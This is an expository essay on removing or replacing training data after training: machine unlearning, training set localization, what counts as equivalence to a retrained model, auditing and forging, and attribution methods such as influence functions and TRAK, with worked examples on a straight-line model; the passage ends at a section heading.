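# Training Set Localization and Training Data Attribution: Removing or Replacing Training Data After Training

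## Changing the training data of a finished model

Suppose a developer finishes training a language model and then finds errors in a few thousand of the training documents. Some contained private medical records that should not have been included, and others gave the wrong dose for a common drug. The developer wants the model that training would have produced without the records and with the doses corrected. A model has training set localization if some procedure can take the examples to remove and their replacements, and return the model that training on the changed data would have produced, without a new training run. Guy Dar named this property in *Localization By Design via Semantic Dropout Masks*, an undated blog essay that cites work from 2024.

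Requests of this kind are older than large language models. Cao and Yang (2015), in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, coined the term machine unlearning for removing the influence of chosen training data from a trained model. Their motivations were privacy, security and usability. On privacy, they cited research in which an attacker could infer patients' genetic markers from a model for dosing the blood thinner warfarin. On security, they described attackers who add doctored examples to the training data of a spam or malware detector; in one case, wrong labels on 3% of the data significantly hurt detection. On usability, they described a member of their lab who lent his laptop to a friend, who searched for the quiz show "Jeopardy!" on it. The lab member kept getting news about the show on his phone even after he deleted the search record, because the deletion did not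 remove what the system had already derived from it.

Privacy law has since added another reason to remove data. *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality* (2026) notes that Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act let people demand the erasure of their data. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) adds copyright disputes, licensing disputes and companies' own data governance rules to the list of reasons. Researchers, who may not plan to release the altered model, want to know whether a model's behavior came from a particular body of text. The cleanest evidence would be a model trained without that text.

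The obvious way to remove or replace training data is to correct the dataset and train again from scratch. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., 2026) calls this the straightforward solution but notes that it is inefficient, especially for larger models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which roughly $500 million went to the final training runs behind released models such as GPT-4.5. The smaller figure is the relevant one here, because a developer who retrains on corrected data has already worked out how to train the model and repeats only the final run. Retraining is still expensive when only a few thousand documents need to change, and another deletion request may arrive soon after. An earlier Epoch AI study projected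 that the largest single runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if costs kept growing at the same rate.

### What training does

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of arithmetic. The adjustable numbers in that arithmetic are its parameters, or weights, and large language models have billions of them. Triantafillou and colleagues define training as the search for parameters that minimise the error on a finite set of examples. The loss is the number that measures this error. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the word that came next.

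To bring the loss down, the training program computes a gradient, which lists for every parameter how steeply the loss rises as that parameter increases. It then moves each parameter a small distance in the downhill direction. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, write one such step on one example; in slightly simplified notation it is

θ_new = θ − η ∇ℓ(z; θ)

where θ stands for all the parameters, z for the training example, ℓ for the loss on it, ∇ℓ for the gradient, and η for the size of the step. Training a large network means taking a very large number of these steps, usually on a small batch of examples at a time. Notice that θ appears inside the gradient. How an example moves the parameters depends on where the parameters already are, and so on every example that came earlier.

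### From locating a behaviour to rewriting the data

Dar develops training set localization from the older and narrower idea of localization, which he defines as the ability to isolate all and only the parameters that correspond to a certain behaviour. He uses "behaviour" loosely, for facts, skills, tasks and whatever else a model picks up in training. The selection must include all of the responsible parameters because the behaviour can survive if some are left in, and only those parameters because removing ones that serve something else does damage elsewhere in the model.

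He lists four uses for it:

- Tracing finds the portion of the model behind a behaviour, for debugging or for study.
- Removing takes a behaviour out without seriously disturbing the rest.
- Substitution puts one behaviour in the place of another, such as a corrected fact for a wrong one.
- Steering changes the behaviour only while the network is processing an input, and leaves the stored parameters as they were.

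Dar acknowledges that this definition is idealized. In real networks the same neurons take part in many behaviours (researchers call this superposition), so some overlap is inevitable, and he accepts a trace of the old behaviour after its removal and a little harm to others. Ordinary training isn't designed to keep behaviours apart, so he is interested in localization by design, which means training a model from the start so that its behaviours are separable later. The earlier designs he reviews can localize only behaviours that the user picked in advance, or a closed set that emerged during training. A batch of bad documents discovered a year after release may well correspond to neither.

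The extended definition moves from behaviours to the data themselves. Let M be the existing model and T its training set. M is localized by design in the extended sense if it comes with an algorithm A(S, S′), which accepts any subset S of T together with another set of samples S′. The algorithm returns a new model M′, and M′ has to be equivalent to a model that was trained on

T′ = T ∪ S′ ∖ S

The symbol ∪ joins two sets, and ∖ removes the elements of one set from another. In the developer's case, S holds the medical records and the faulty dosage pages, and S′ holds the corrected pages. The definition covers pure removal when S′ is empty and pure addition when S is empty.

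The formula is ambiguous as written. The sensible reading is (T ∖ S) ∪ S′, which removes S from T and then adds S′, and T′ has that meaning from here on. Joining T and S′ first and then subtracting S would delete anything that belongs to both S and S′. For example, if the developer pulls a folder of ten pages, corrects one, and submits the whole folder again as S′, the nine unchanged pages are in both sets and would be deleted. When S and S′ have no member in common, joining first gives the same result as the sensible reading. Computing S′ ∖ S first and adding the result to T would never remove anything from T, which cannot be what Dar intended.

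The definition also doesn't limit what A may do. A procedure that kept a copy of T and trained the model again would qualify, so every model whose developer kept the data and the code would have the property. The definition is meaningful only if it also requires A to avoid retraining and use much less compute. Dar clearly wants this, since his aim is to intervene on the training set in retrospect.

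He calls the extended definition "unrealistic". To get closer to it, he proposes semantic dropout masks, which would make inputs with similar meanings update overlapping parts of the network. He describes this proposal as "somewhat vague and theoretic" and reports no experiments, so the essay defines a clear goal but gives no evidence that a large network can meet it.

Training data attribution is a less demanding task than training set localization. It estimates how much particular training examples contributed to a particular behaviour of a model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) describes the predictive version of the task, which is to choose a measurement, such as the loss on one test question, and predict without retraining what its value would have been had the training data been different. Influence functions, a well-known tool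 for this, track the effect of slightly changing how much one example counts. Attribution produces a number for each pair of example and behaviour, whereas A has to produce a working model that gives the right answer to every question at once. Dar accordingly calls training set localization a "dramatic extension" of attribution, and expects attribution to follow from it as a corollary. In principle it does, because anyone who has both M and M′ can measure how they differ on any behaviour. But ranking every document in T this way would take one call to A per document, so the corollary is useful only if A takes very little compute.

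### A model that meets the definition exactly

For some simple models A exists, and it takes a few lines of arithmetic. Take three training examples, each a pair (x, y): (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 7). The model is a straight line through the origin, y = wx, with the single parameter w. The loss is the sum of the squared errors (y − wx)² over the examples. Its gradient is −2 times the sum of x(y − wx), and the loss is lowest where the gradient is zero. Solving for w gives

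w = (sum of xy) / (sum of x²)

The first sum is 2 + 6 + 21 = 29 and the second is 1 + 4 + 9 = 14, so M has w = 29/14, or about 2.071. The developer writes down these two sums and throws the examples away.

Suppose the developer is asked to remove the third example. It contributed 3 × 7 = 21 to the first sum and 3² = 9 to the second. Subtracting these contributions and dividing the first sum by the second gives 8/5 = 1.6. To correct the example to (3, 5), the developer makes the same subtractions, then adds 15 to the first sum and 9 to the second, and gets 23/14.

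| Training set | Sum of xy | Sum of x² | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| T: (1, 2), (2, 3), (3, 7) | 29 | 14 | 29/14 ≈ 2.071 |
| T′ with (3, 7) removed | 8 | 5 | 8/5 = 1.6 |
| T′ with (3, 5) in its place | 23 | 14 | 23/14 ≈ 1.643 |

A fresh fit to the altered data would give the same values. The amount of computation depends on the sizes of S and S′ but not on the size of T, so a data set of a billion points would be no harder. The same example shows how attribution differs from the full property. At x = 2, the original model predicts about 4.143, and without the third point it predicts 3.2. A perfect attribution method would report a change of −0.943 for that one prediction, while A(S, S′) returns w = 1.6, which gives the prediction at any x.

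Cao and Yang built their approach on this technique. They rewrote learning algorithms so that the model depends on the data only through a small number of sums, which they saved beside the model. To remove an example, they subtracted its share from each sum. The method also works for models other than straight lines. A naive Bayes classifier, for instance, can separate spam from ordinary mail using sums that count how often each word occurs in each class. For Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, retraining without one polluted sample took more than a day on a real data set from the company Huawei, while their method took less than a second. They changed between 20 and 300 lines of code in each system they modified.

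### Why a deep network has no such summary

The two sums are enough because they determine the gradient at every value of w. For the straight line, that gradient is 2 × (14w − 29), so computing it doesn't require the individual examples. In a deep network, an example's gradient depends on the parameters through many layers of nonlinear arithmetic, and no short list of totals captures how it changes. Finding what the examples in T would contribute at new parameter values generally requires running them through the network again, which is all or much of the work of retraining.

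The order of the examples can also change the result of training. This happens even with the straight line if it is trained the way people train networks, with one small step per example instead of an exact solution. Suppose training starts at w = 0, uses a step size of 0.05, and visits each of the three original examples once. In the order given, w goes to 0.2, then 0.72, then 2.172. In the reverse order, it goes to 2.1, then 1.86, then 1.874. The results differ even though the data and both stored sums are identical.

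Subtraction also fails in the reverse-order run, where the example (3, 7) came first and moved w by 2.1. Subtracting 2.1 from the final value of 1.874 gives −0.226, so the line slopes the wrong way. A run in the same order that skips the example ends at 0.74. The results differ because the two later steps started from the value of w after the step on (3, 7) and partly corrected for that step. Subtracting an unwanted example's step gives the right answer only when that example comes last.

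For a straight line, more training would remove this difference. The loss has a single lowest point, so many more passes with shrinking steps would bring both runs to 2.071, whatever the order. The loss of a deep network has no such single lowest point, so further training cannot be relied on to erase the effect of order. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that language models which go through the same training stages in a different order reach different internal states and behaviours. A procedure that uses only M and the examples in S can therefore go wrong, because the right correction depends on the training path, which is often unknown. The paper's argument does not extend to procedures that also use the remaining data, or to training that prepares for later removal.

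The order of the training data also complicates the definition of A. If shuffling T′ changes the outcome, then "a model that was trained on T′" describes many different networks, and M′ cannot be identical to all of them. Checking the answer for a network therefore requires first defining "equivalent", whereas the answer for the straight line could be checked to the last decimal.

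## Deciding what the altered model must match

Dar does not define "equivalent". It could mean identical weights, the same distribution of models over many training runs, nearly the same predictions, or the same behaviour on a few chosen tests. Each meaning compares M′ with a retrained reference, a model actually trained on T′. Some are much harder to satisfy than others, and a developer who needs only a weak one would waste effort on a strong one.

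### Four senses of "equivalent"

The strictest standard requires the altered model to have the same weights as the retrained reference. Training involves random choices, mainly the starting values of the parameters and the order of the examples, which the training program derives from a number called the seed. Once the developer fixes the seed and the order, the retrained reference is one particular network, though a second run may not reproduce it to the last digit. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, explain that computers round their sums, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). The software also runs speed tests on the hardware and uses the results to choose its method of calculation, which can change the order of addition from one run to the next. The weights therefore have to match only up to these rounding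 differences. A researcher who wants to know what a text did to one specific model needs this standard.

A developer who doesn't care about the seed can ask for the same distribution of models. Imagine training on T′ a thousand times with different seeds, then training on T a thousand times and applying the procedure A to each result. If the two collections of networks are statistically the same, A is what Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, call an exact unlearning algorithm. (They consider removal only, so S′ is empty.) An approximate version allows a gap set by two numbers, ε and δ. Write R for the retrained reference. For every set O of possible models,

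Pr[M′ ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R ∈ O] + δ

and the same must hold with M′ and R swapped. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no outcome is more than about 1.105 times as likely under one procedure as under the other. Someone who inspects M′ can then learn hardly anything about the removed records that R wouldn't also reveal, so this is the natural sense for privacy requests. But it describes the procedure A. Nobody can look at a single M′ and see whether it came from the right distribution.

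The third sense, retrain equivalence, concerns predictions. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* defines the distance between the two models on m test inputs x₁, …, x_m as

d(M′, R) = (1/m) Σᵢ ‖Pred(M′, xᵢ) − Pred(R, xᵢ)‖²

where Pred is the list of numbers a model outputs and ‖·‖² adds up the squares of the differences. Retrain equivalence holds if d is no larger than a tolerance chosen in advance. This suits a developer who is replacing a model in a product and wants it to answer as a retrained one would.

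Because d is an average, it can be small even when M′ fails badly on one input. Suppose M′ agrees exactly with R on 999 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. On the remaining question, about a patient in the deleted records, M′ gives the two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, where R gives 0.1 and 0.9. That question contributes 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28, so d is 0.00128, which is within a tolerance of 0.01. The developer should therefore compute d separately on questions about S.

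The weakest sense covers only a few chosen behaviours. M′ gives the corrected dose, doesn't recite the medical records, and does as well as before on general exams. This may be all the developer needs for the wrong dose, but it's too weak for the records, since a filter that blocks questions about the patients would pass the test while the records stayed in the weights.

### How much of the difference is chance

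When the seed is free to vary, part of any mismatch with a retrained model is due to chance. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, separate out that part for attribution methods. Let f be some output of a model retrained on T′, E[f] its average over seeds, and f̂ the output that an attribution method predicts. The expected squared error has two parts:

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + E[(f − E[f])²]

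The first term on the right is the reducible error, which a better method would shrink. The second is the irreducible error, which measures how much the output varies from seed to seed and is the same for every method.

The straight line y = wx illustrates both terms. Training without (3, 7), again with one step per example, ends at w = 0.72 in the given order and 0.74 in the reverse order. At x = 2 the two lines predict 1.44 and 1.48, which average 1.46. If an attribution method predicts 1.50, its reducible error is 0.04² = 0.0016 and the irreducible error is 0.02² = 0.0004, for a total of 0.0020. A perfect method would predict 1.46 and still have an error of 0.0004.

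The same spread limits how tight a tolerance can sensibly be. The two retrained lines differ by 0.04 at x = 2, a squared distance of 0.0016, so with a tolerance of 0.001 they would fail to match each other. It makes sense to measure the distances between several retrained references first and use them to set the tolerance.

Ilyas and Engstrom remove the irreducible part by using a single-model setting, in which the original run and the retraining share the same seed, data order and every other source of randomness. A developer whose original run used the given order must then match 1.44, and 1.48 is wrong. They use this setting to test MAGIC, a method that computes influence functions exactly. They also point out that averaging the single-model answers over many seeds gives the answer to the usual question.

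The single-model setting requires a record of the seed and the order of the training data. Its result covers only one run and may be a quirk of that run. This is enough for debugging a released model, where only that model's seed is needed, but a claim that a certain text tends to produce a certain behaviour requires several seeds.

### What a change to the data leaves open

A fixed seed still doesn't determine the target, because T′ is a set and training needs a sequence, so someone has to decide where the examples in S′ go. In the straight-line example, suppose (3, 5) replaces (3, 7). Then w finishes at 1.572 if the new example takes the old one's place at the end, and at 1.53 if it goes first. Developers train language models in stages, so they also have to decide whether a corrected page joins, for example, the huge general corpus at the start or a small curated set at the end.

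Removal is similarly ambiguous. In Ilyas and Engstrom's setup, each training step has a fixed batch of examples and a fixed step size, and a data weight multiplies each example's loss. Setting the weight to 0 removes the example but leaves its slot in the batch empty. Later examples stay in their original batches, and the number and sizes of the steps don't change.

A developer who rebuilt the dataset without S and retrained would probably close the gap S left, which moves later examples into different batches. The run would also end sooner unless other text replaced S. The shortfall is tiny if S is a few thousand documents out of billions, but not if it is a tenth of the corpus. A model retrained on less text may be worse at everything for reasons unrelated to the content of S. If other text replaces S, the comparison between M and the retrained model mixes the effect of removing S with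 the effect of adding the replacement text.

The learning-rate schedule, which sets the step size at each point of the run, raises the same problem. Developers usually lower the step size toward the end. A shorter run either compresses the whole schedule into fewer steps or stops before the step size has fully decreased. I see no choice that is right for every purpose, but the developer has to settle on one before testing. Otherwise, the developer couldn't tell whether a mismatch between M′ and R came from the schedule.

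### Testing predictions and output margins

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) grades attribution, so it checks predictions about M′ and never examines M′ itself. Chen and colleagues define it for one test question as follows:

1. Choose a random subset of T of a fixed size, such as 1% of the examples.
2. Have the attribution method predict how the model's loss on the question would change without that subset.
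3. Retrain without the subset and measure the actual change.
4. Repeat this for many random subsets, rank them by predicted change and by actual change, and compute the correlation between the two rankings.

A method's LDS is the average over many questions. A score of 1 means the rankings agree perfectly, and guessing would score 0.

The LDS compares only ranks, so it doesn't measure errors in size. If the true changes in loss are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 and the method predicts 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, it scores a perfect 1 even though every prediction is ten times too large. Chen and colleagues therefore also use a reconstruction error, which adds up the squared differences between the estimated and exact influence of every training example on every question.

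Random subsets also differ from most real requests. A random 1% of T will rarely contain every copy of a widely repeated fact, whereas a developer correcting that fact wants to change all of them. Georgiev and colleagues cite earlier work in which predictors fitted on random subsets stayed accurate on non-random ones, but a developer with an unusual S should still retrain once or twice without S itself.

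To test an actual M′, Georgiev and colleagues propose the KL divergence of margins (KLoM). A margin measures how strongly a classifier favours the correct label over the others. The tester trains many models on T′, applies the removal procedure to many models trained on T, and records every model's margin on one input x. KLoM is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two resulting distributions of margins, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, and it is 0 when they coincide. The tester repeats the calculation for removed examples, remaining examples and examples that no model saw. Georgiev and colleagues report the 95th percentile of KLoM in each group, because the average can be low even when some examples have a high KLoM.

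KLoM accounts for random variation between seeds. If both sets of margins are normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ and means Δ apart, KLoM is Δ²/(2σ²). A gap of 1 between the means gives a KLoM of 2 when σ is 0.5, but only 0.125 when σ is 2, because the retrained models then typically differ from one another by more than 1.

The test checks one input at a time, so it can miss a pattern that shows only across several answers. It also can't detect knowledge that stays in the weights without affecting the margins. Running it requires many retrained models, and retraining is what the developer wanted to avoid. In practice, researchers can run the test on small models and then have to hope that the procedure being tested works as well on a large one.

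### Looking for traces of the removed data

Membership inference tests whether an attacker can still recognize the removed examples. The attacker can exploit models' tendency to be more confident on examples they trained on. In U-LiRA, a version that Georgiev and colleagues describe, the tester trains many models and removes the same examples from each. The tester then picks, with equal probability, a removed example or one the models never saw, and shows the attacker a model's output on it. The attacker knows how outputs are usually distributed in each case and guesses which case is more likely. After good removal, the guesses should be right about half the time.

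Georgiev and colleagues observe that a model ruined by the removal procedure also passes this test. If M becomes a random classifier, its outputs give the attacker no way to tell removed examples from unseen ones. KLoM detects this failure because it compares the altered model with retrained models, which aren't random. The test can also wrongly suggest that a model trained on S. If S consists of hospital records and the unseen examples are ordinary web pages, an attacker may tell them apart by subject even when the model trained on neither. Running the same attack on the retrained reference would reveal this error.

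In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) use membership inference to bound ε from below. In one experiment, they added a random half of 4,500 images to the training set, trained a small image classifier, and then ran a removal procedure on that half. Their auditor used the resulting model to guess which of the 4,500 images had been in the training set, and could abstain on a third of them. The number of correct guesses gives a lower bound on ε at 95% confidence. They ran similar tests on a small language model trained on Shakespeare.

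| Removal method | Images, S chosen at random | Images, S mostly from separate classes | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large correction based on the curvature of the loss | 142.5 | 10 | 4.18 |
| Raising the loss on S, then training on the rest | 79.5 | 86 | 0.17 |
| Further training on the rest only | 81.5 | 84 | 16.06 |

An ε of 142.5 permits probabilities to differ by a factor of e^142.5, which is no protection. The curvature method's guarantee is proven only for convex losses, and a neural network's loss isn't convex. The table also shows that the result depends heavily on the data. Raising the loss on S left almost no detectable trace in the Shakespeare model but a very large one in the image classifier.

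A high bound can disprove a claim of removal, but a low bound can't establish one. For model clipping, a method that adds noise to the weights and has a guarantee that holds for neural networks, the bound stayed near 0 even at settings that guaranteed only ε = 100,000. That guarantee is too loose to be meaningful, so the low bound could reflect good removal or a weak auditor, a doubt that Sarmasarkar and colleagues raise themselves.

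Relearning tests check whether knowledge that no longer shows in a model's outputs is still in its weights. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) describes one for language models with edited facts, in which the edited model is retrained on the original answers for half of those facts and then tested on the other half. The original answers came back more slowly, or not at all, when the edit targeted the part of the network that looks facts up. The test uses the other half because any model can learn the answers it is trained on. If retraining a model on some patients' diagnoses brings back other patients' diagnoses, those other diagnoses were probably still in its weights.

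To judge M′, the tester has to give the retrained reference, R, the same further training on the removed facts. Some of these facts are easy to infer from the rest of T′, so R would learn them quickly too. The test points to leftover knowledge only if M′ learns the facts faster than R does. Slower learning doesn't prove removal either, since a damaged model may learn everything slowly. The result also depends on the step size, the number of steps and which facts are used. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* lists relearning among the common evaluations for language models, and cites several reviews which found that current evaluation protocols can mislead.

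### Why the weights cannot prove removal

A patient or a regulator usually can't retrain the model, and may have only the weights to inspect. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that no one can tell from the weights alone whether the developer removed the data, because different datasets can produce the same weights. For the straight line, the three original examples gave w = 29/14, and the single example (14, 29) gives the same value. Someone who has only w therefore can't tell whether (3, 7) was in the data.

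For a neural network, their argument works one training step at a time. A step depends on the average gradient of a batch, and a different batch without the unwanted example may have nearly the same average. A dishonest developer can search for such batches and swap them into the training log at every step that used the example. The log then describes a run on T without S that ends in the original weights. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. It lets the developer present the unchanged model as retrained.

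Thudi and colleagues' proof that forging is possible uses averages of gradients. Let σ² be the total variance of the gradient of a single example. The average over b independent examples is within a distance r of the overall mean with probability at least 1 − σ²/(br²). If the averages of two batches are both within r of the mean, they are within 2r of each other. With σ² = 1, r = 0.1 and b = 1,000, the probability is at least 0.9 for each batch, and it approaches 1 as b grows. The theorem assumes that the developer can choose the batch size and keep drawing examples from the same source, and that the verifier tolerates some error. In a small test on handwritten digits, the researchers tried many random batches of 1,000 images and kept the best. The resulting parameters were within about 10⁻⁶ of the originals after one step.

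Later work disputes how far this threatens an audit of the training log. Suliman and colleagues measured the noise between honest repetitions of the same step and found that the errors in existing forgeries were often several orders of magnitude larger. A verifier who sets the tolerance at the level of the noise would catch these forgeries. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) show in *The Measure of Deception* that examples that can stand in for a given one are extremely rare. In linear regression with 100 numbers per example, their general bound on the volume of such examples shrinks by a factor of 10⁴⁹ when the tolerance becomes ten times smaller. They conclude that forged data would look unusual enough for statistical tests to detect. However, a forger searches for such examples deliberately, and Thudi and colleagues' forger uses only genuine training examples, so the size of the error is a better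 clue than a check for strange individual examples, which wouldn't find anything.

Both replies assume a verifier with access to the batches and the intermediate weights, so Thudi and colleagues' argument still holds for someone who has only the final model. The argument matters less for a developer whose goal is correct behaviour. If S contained only duplicates of pages that remain in T′, M may already predict what R would, and the developer could be right to leave it unchanged. But a copyright holder who wants to know whether the developer stopped using a book needs evidence about the process.

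*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) likewise calls definitions based on a retrained model "generally not auditable", and proposes a statistical test of independence that doesn't need one. *zkUnlearner* (2025) instead has the developer prove that it ran the right computation, using zero-knowledge proofs, which can convince a verifier that a calculation was correct without revealing the data. It also adds defences against two known forging methods. Thudi and colleagues would require some check of this kind even for removal methods with a mathematical guarantee, since the guarantee applies only if the developer ran the method.

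## Predicting the effect of a data change without retraining

A developer who can't afford a retrained reference can still try to predict some of the reference's outputs, such as the probability it gives to the wrong dose. Attribution methods make these predictions from the existing training run, the finished weights, or models trained on other selections of the data. Most of these methods start from the same approximation.

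### The first-order prediction

Before any change, the examples in T have a data weight of 1 and those in S′ have a data weight of 0. Removing an example changes its weight from 1 to 0, adding one changes its weight from 0 to 1, and a substitution does both. Given a seed and a data order, training turns a list of data weights into one model, and a measurement turns that model into a number. Ilyas and Engstrom call the mapping from data weights to this number the model output function, f.

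Computing f at new data weights means retraining, but its slope at the old ones may be within reach. Let τᵢ be the rate at which f changes as the data weight of example i changes slightly while all the others stay put. This rate is the influence function. If f followed a straight line from the old data weights to the new ones, the output after training on T′ would be

f(T′) ≈ f(T) − (sum of τᵢ over S) + (sum of τⱼ over S′)

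The three-point example shows how good this guess is. Let f be the slope w, and let a be the data weight of (3, 7). The best fit is then w = (8 + 21a)/(5 + 9a), and its rate of change is 33/(5 + 9a)². At a = 1 the rate is 33/196, or about 0.168, so the formula predicts that removing the point lowers w from 2.071 to 1.903. The true value is 1.6, so the predicted change has the right sign but is only about a third of the actual change.

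The rate grows as the point loses weight, from 0.168 at a = 1 to 0.366 at a = 0.5 and 1.32 at a = 0. This happens because (3, 7) has high leverage, supplying 9 of the 14 units in the sum of x². The smaller this sum, the more the line moves when a point's weight changes. Lowering the weight of (3, 7) shrinks the weighted sum, so each further reduction moves the line more.

The prediction is much more accurate for replacing (3, 7) with (3, 5). The new point's rate, measured at a data weight of 0, is −51/196, or about −0.260. The predicted slope is 2.071 − 0.168 − 0.260 = 1.643, which matches the slope from retraining exactly. This is because both points have x = 3, so moving a share t of the weight from one to the other leaves the sum of x² at 14. The slope is therefore (29 − 6t)/14, which is a straight line in t.

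For this model, the predicted change always equals the true change multiplied by the new sum of x² and divided by the old one:

| Change to T | Predicted w | True w | Predicted change ÷ true change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove (3, 7) | 1.903 | 1.6 | 5/14 |
| Add (3, 5) and keep (3, 7) | 1.811 | 1.913 | 23/14 |
| Replace (3, 7) with (3, 5) | 1.643 | 1.643 | 14/14 |
| Replace (3, 7) with (2, 5) | 2.026 | 2 | 9/14 |

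Among a million points with similar values of x, each would have a leverage of about one in a million, and the error would be negligible. But a small share of the data can have high leverage on a particular question. A model's answer about a rare drug may depend almost entirely on the few pages that mention the drug, however large the rest of the corpus is.

### The inverse-Hessian formula

The slope of f was easy to find for the straight line because w has a formula. For models without such a formula, *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought a classic result from statistics into machine learning. The result requires the Hessian, H, a table of second derivatives that describes how the gradient of the total loss changes with the parameters.

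At the lowest point of the loss, the gradients of all the examples add up to zero. Removing example z takes its gradient ∇ℓ(z) out of the sum, so the remaining gradients add up to −∇ℓ(z). The parameters have to move until the sum is zero again. If the curvature stays roughly constant, moving them by Δθ changes the sum by HΔθ, and so

Δθ ≈ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

To get the effect on an output, the developer multiplies Δθ by the gradient of that output. For the straight line, H is 2 × 14 = 28, and the gradient of the loss on (3, 7) at w = 29/14 is −33/7. Dividing this gradient by H gives −33/196, the same first-order change as before.

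The formula for replacing a training example z with z′ uses the difference between their gradients, ∇ℓ(z) − ∇ℓ(z′). Koh and Liang point out that z′ can differ from z by any amount, because weight moves gradually from one example to the other. This makes the formula usable for text, where words can't be changed by small amounts. *CUPID* (2025), which applies influence functions to choosing training data for robots, gives the matching formula for adding an example without replacing one.

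The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum and that the loss has second derivatives and is strictly convex, meaning it curves upward in every direction and has a single lowest point. Koh and Liang first tested the estimates on logistic regression, a linear classifier that fits these assumptions, using handwritten digits. For the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on one test image, the predicted changes closely matched those measured by removing each image and retraining. They also tested a small neural network, which breaks the assumptions, and reported that the estimates remained useful. For the neural network, they retrained from the existing weights, whereas a developer building a retrained reference starts from scratch.

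The evidence is less encouraging for language models. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the effects of reweighting or filtering training data. It also describes an earlier method that used influence functions to choose and alter training examples, but reliably changed behaviour only in image models.

### What the formula measures in a network

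A trained network generally isn't at a minimum, and many settings of its weights can fit the data equally well. As *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains, H may then have no inverse, or the loss may curve downward in some directions, which leaves the formula undefined. The usual fix is to replace H with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which has no downward curvature for common losses, and to add a damping term λ in every direction. Damping shrinks the prediction, and λ = 28 would halve it for the straight line.

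In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) worked out what the repaired formula computes. They divided the disagreement with retraining into five parts:

- The formula describes a model that continues from its existing weights, whereas retraining starts from random ones and can settle at a different minimum.
- Damping keeps the parameters close to where they were.
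- Training usually stops early. A retrained model may differ because it trained for longer, whichever example is missing.
- The formula follows a straight line where the true response curves.
- Software only approximates H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z), since the exact calculation is too large.

The experiments covered tasks from regression to language modelling. The first three parts accounted for most of the disagreement, and the last two were at least ten times smaller for most networks. Calculating the inverse Hessian more accurately would therefore barely help, because the formula already gives a fairly accurate estimate of a different quantity.

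They named that answer the proximal Bregman response function. For removing z from n examples, it is the set of parameters θ that minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ D(θ, θ_M; zᵢ) − (1/n) ℓ(z; θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ_M‖²

where θ_M stands for the weights of M. The term D measures how far the new outputs on a training example are from M's outputs, and is zero when they agree. The second term rewards a higher loss on z, and the third keeps the weights close to M's. The result is a model that fits z less well while otherwise answering much as M does.

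Bae and colleagues argue convincingly that this suits tasks such as finding mislabelled examples, where the developer only needs to see which examples M's answers depend on. It is a poor way to predict a model trained on T′. If an early example changed the course of training, M's current weights may show little trace of it, and the formula does not account for how training unfolded. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses the same damped approximation for language models, so its results also describe the region around the final weights.

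*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) groups the main ways of scaling this approach to large models into approximating the Hessian, compressing gradients, and following the path of training. Another method avoids derivatives but requires training many models.

### Datamodels and TRAK

A datamodel, as described in *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023), is a regression fitted to the results of real training runs. The developer draws many random subsets of T, trains a model on each, and records each model's output on one question. A linear regression then assigns each training example a score, so that the scores in a subset add up to roughly the output of the model trained on that subset. A penalty on the size of the scores pushes most of them toward zero.

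In the three-point example, training on each pair of points gives slopes of 1.6, 2.3 and 2.077. Scores of 0.912 for (1, 2), 0.688 for (2, 3) and 1.388 for (3, 7) add up to the correct slope for every pair, apart from rounding. But all three scores add up to 2.988, while the slope for the full data set is 2.071. The scores are unreliable for data sets that differ in size from the subsets used to fit them, so a developer who plans to remove 1% of T should fit them to subsets that leave out about 1%. Examples in S′ get scores only if they are in the pool from the start.

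Park and colleagues treat datamodels as an accuracy target for other methods, because the predictions correlate well with real retraining but require thousands of models. Their own method, TRAK, needs only a handful. It has five steps:

1. Approximate the network by a linear function of its parameters around the final weights. The gradient of the output on each example then plays the part that x plays in the straight-line model.
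2. Multiply each gradient by a random matrix. This shortens a list of millions of numbers to a manageable length and, with high probability, roughly preserves the dot products between gradients, which the next step uses.
3. Apply the known formula for removing one example from a logistic regression.
4. Average the results over several trained models.
5. Set weak scores to zero and shrink the rest.

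The formula behind the third step includes a correction for leverage. For the straight line, the corresponding correction divides the first-order change by one minus the leverage. For (3, 7), dividing −0.168 by 5/14 gives −0.471, which is the true change. The correction is exact here because the straight-line model is linear. TRAK's first step replaces a network with a linear model, and correcting for leverage cannot remove the error this introduces.

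Park and colleagues found that TRAK was 100 to 1,000 times faster than methods of similar accuracy in their tests on image and language tasks. They also applied it to a language model with 300 million parameters. TRAK estimates how a typical retrained model would behave, since it averages over runs and doesn't use the order of the data.

### Following the training run

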